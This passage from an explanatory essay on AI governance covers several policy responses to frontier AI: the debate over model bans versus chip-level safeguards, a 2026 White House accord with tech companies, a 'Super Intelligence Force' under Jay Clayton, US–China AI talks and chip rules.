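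This shows that people evade restrictions but does not measure how much danger remains. We cannot infer how a terrorist would behave from an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people use a monitored service and ten of them intend harm. If a ban drives only those ten to a hidden copy, the authorities can no longer monitor them and gain nothing. But if the ten need a large cluster that they cannot hide, the ban stops them. Gomes's argument is therefore stronger for small models that run on a laptop than for one as large as Kimi K3.

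He would prefer to distribute models widely and place safeguards in the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running. Monitored cloud services with subsidised access are another alternative to a simple ban. But an international body would probably have to oversee the chips, so even this plan for openness centralises some power. Whoever controlled the approval system could also use it against political opponents unless several parties had to agree.

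### What governments have done

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to police themselves, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and leaves the companies separate, so it does little to centralise AI development.

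On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff and must recommend within 120 days what role the government should play in overseeing AI.

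Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes the Super Intelligence Force's job as coordination rather than conventional regulation. Its members will review how companies report hacks and other failures, and how the government could respond using its existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Despite its name, the force is not a Manhattan Project, since Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not work as a research laboratory.

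The force does centralise decisions within the executive branch, by putting AI policy under an official who also oversees the intelligence agencies, which have an obvious use for restricted hacking models. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and the commission used much the same reasoning for its Manhattan Project proposal. If the force later gained control over access to frontier models, courts and legislators would need their own access to check how it used that power.

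The United States and China have moved only slightly towards joint control. Axios reported on 25 September that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November, and the American announcement included a channel for discussing incidents. Four days later, Cybernews reports, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI. An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding without restricting anyone's models. It would be a step towards the two-country monopoly in the forum essay only if the two governments began to stop others from building advanced AI.

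The June order against Anthropic and the November chip rule went further than the accord or the dialogue. Through them, the American government claimed power over who may use a frontier model and who may rent the chips to train one. It can therefore control much of the spread of AI without owning a frontier project. Clayton's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027, if the 120 days began with the announcement.
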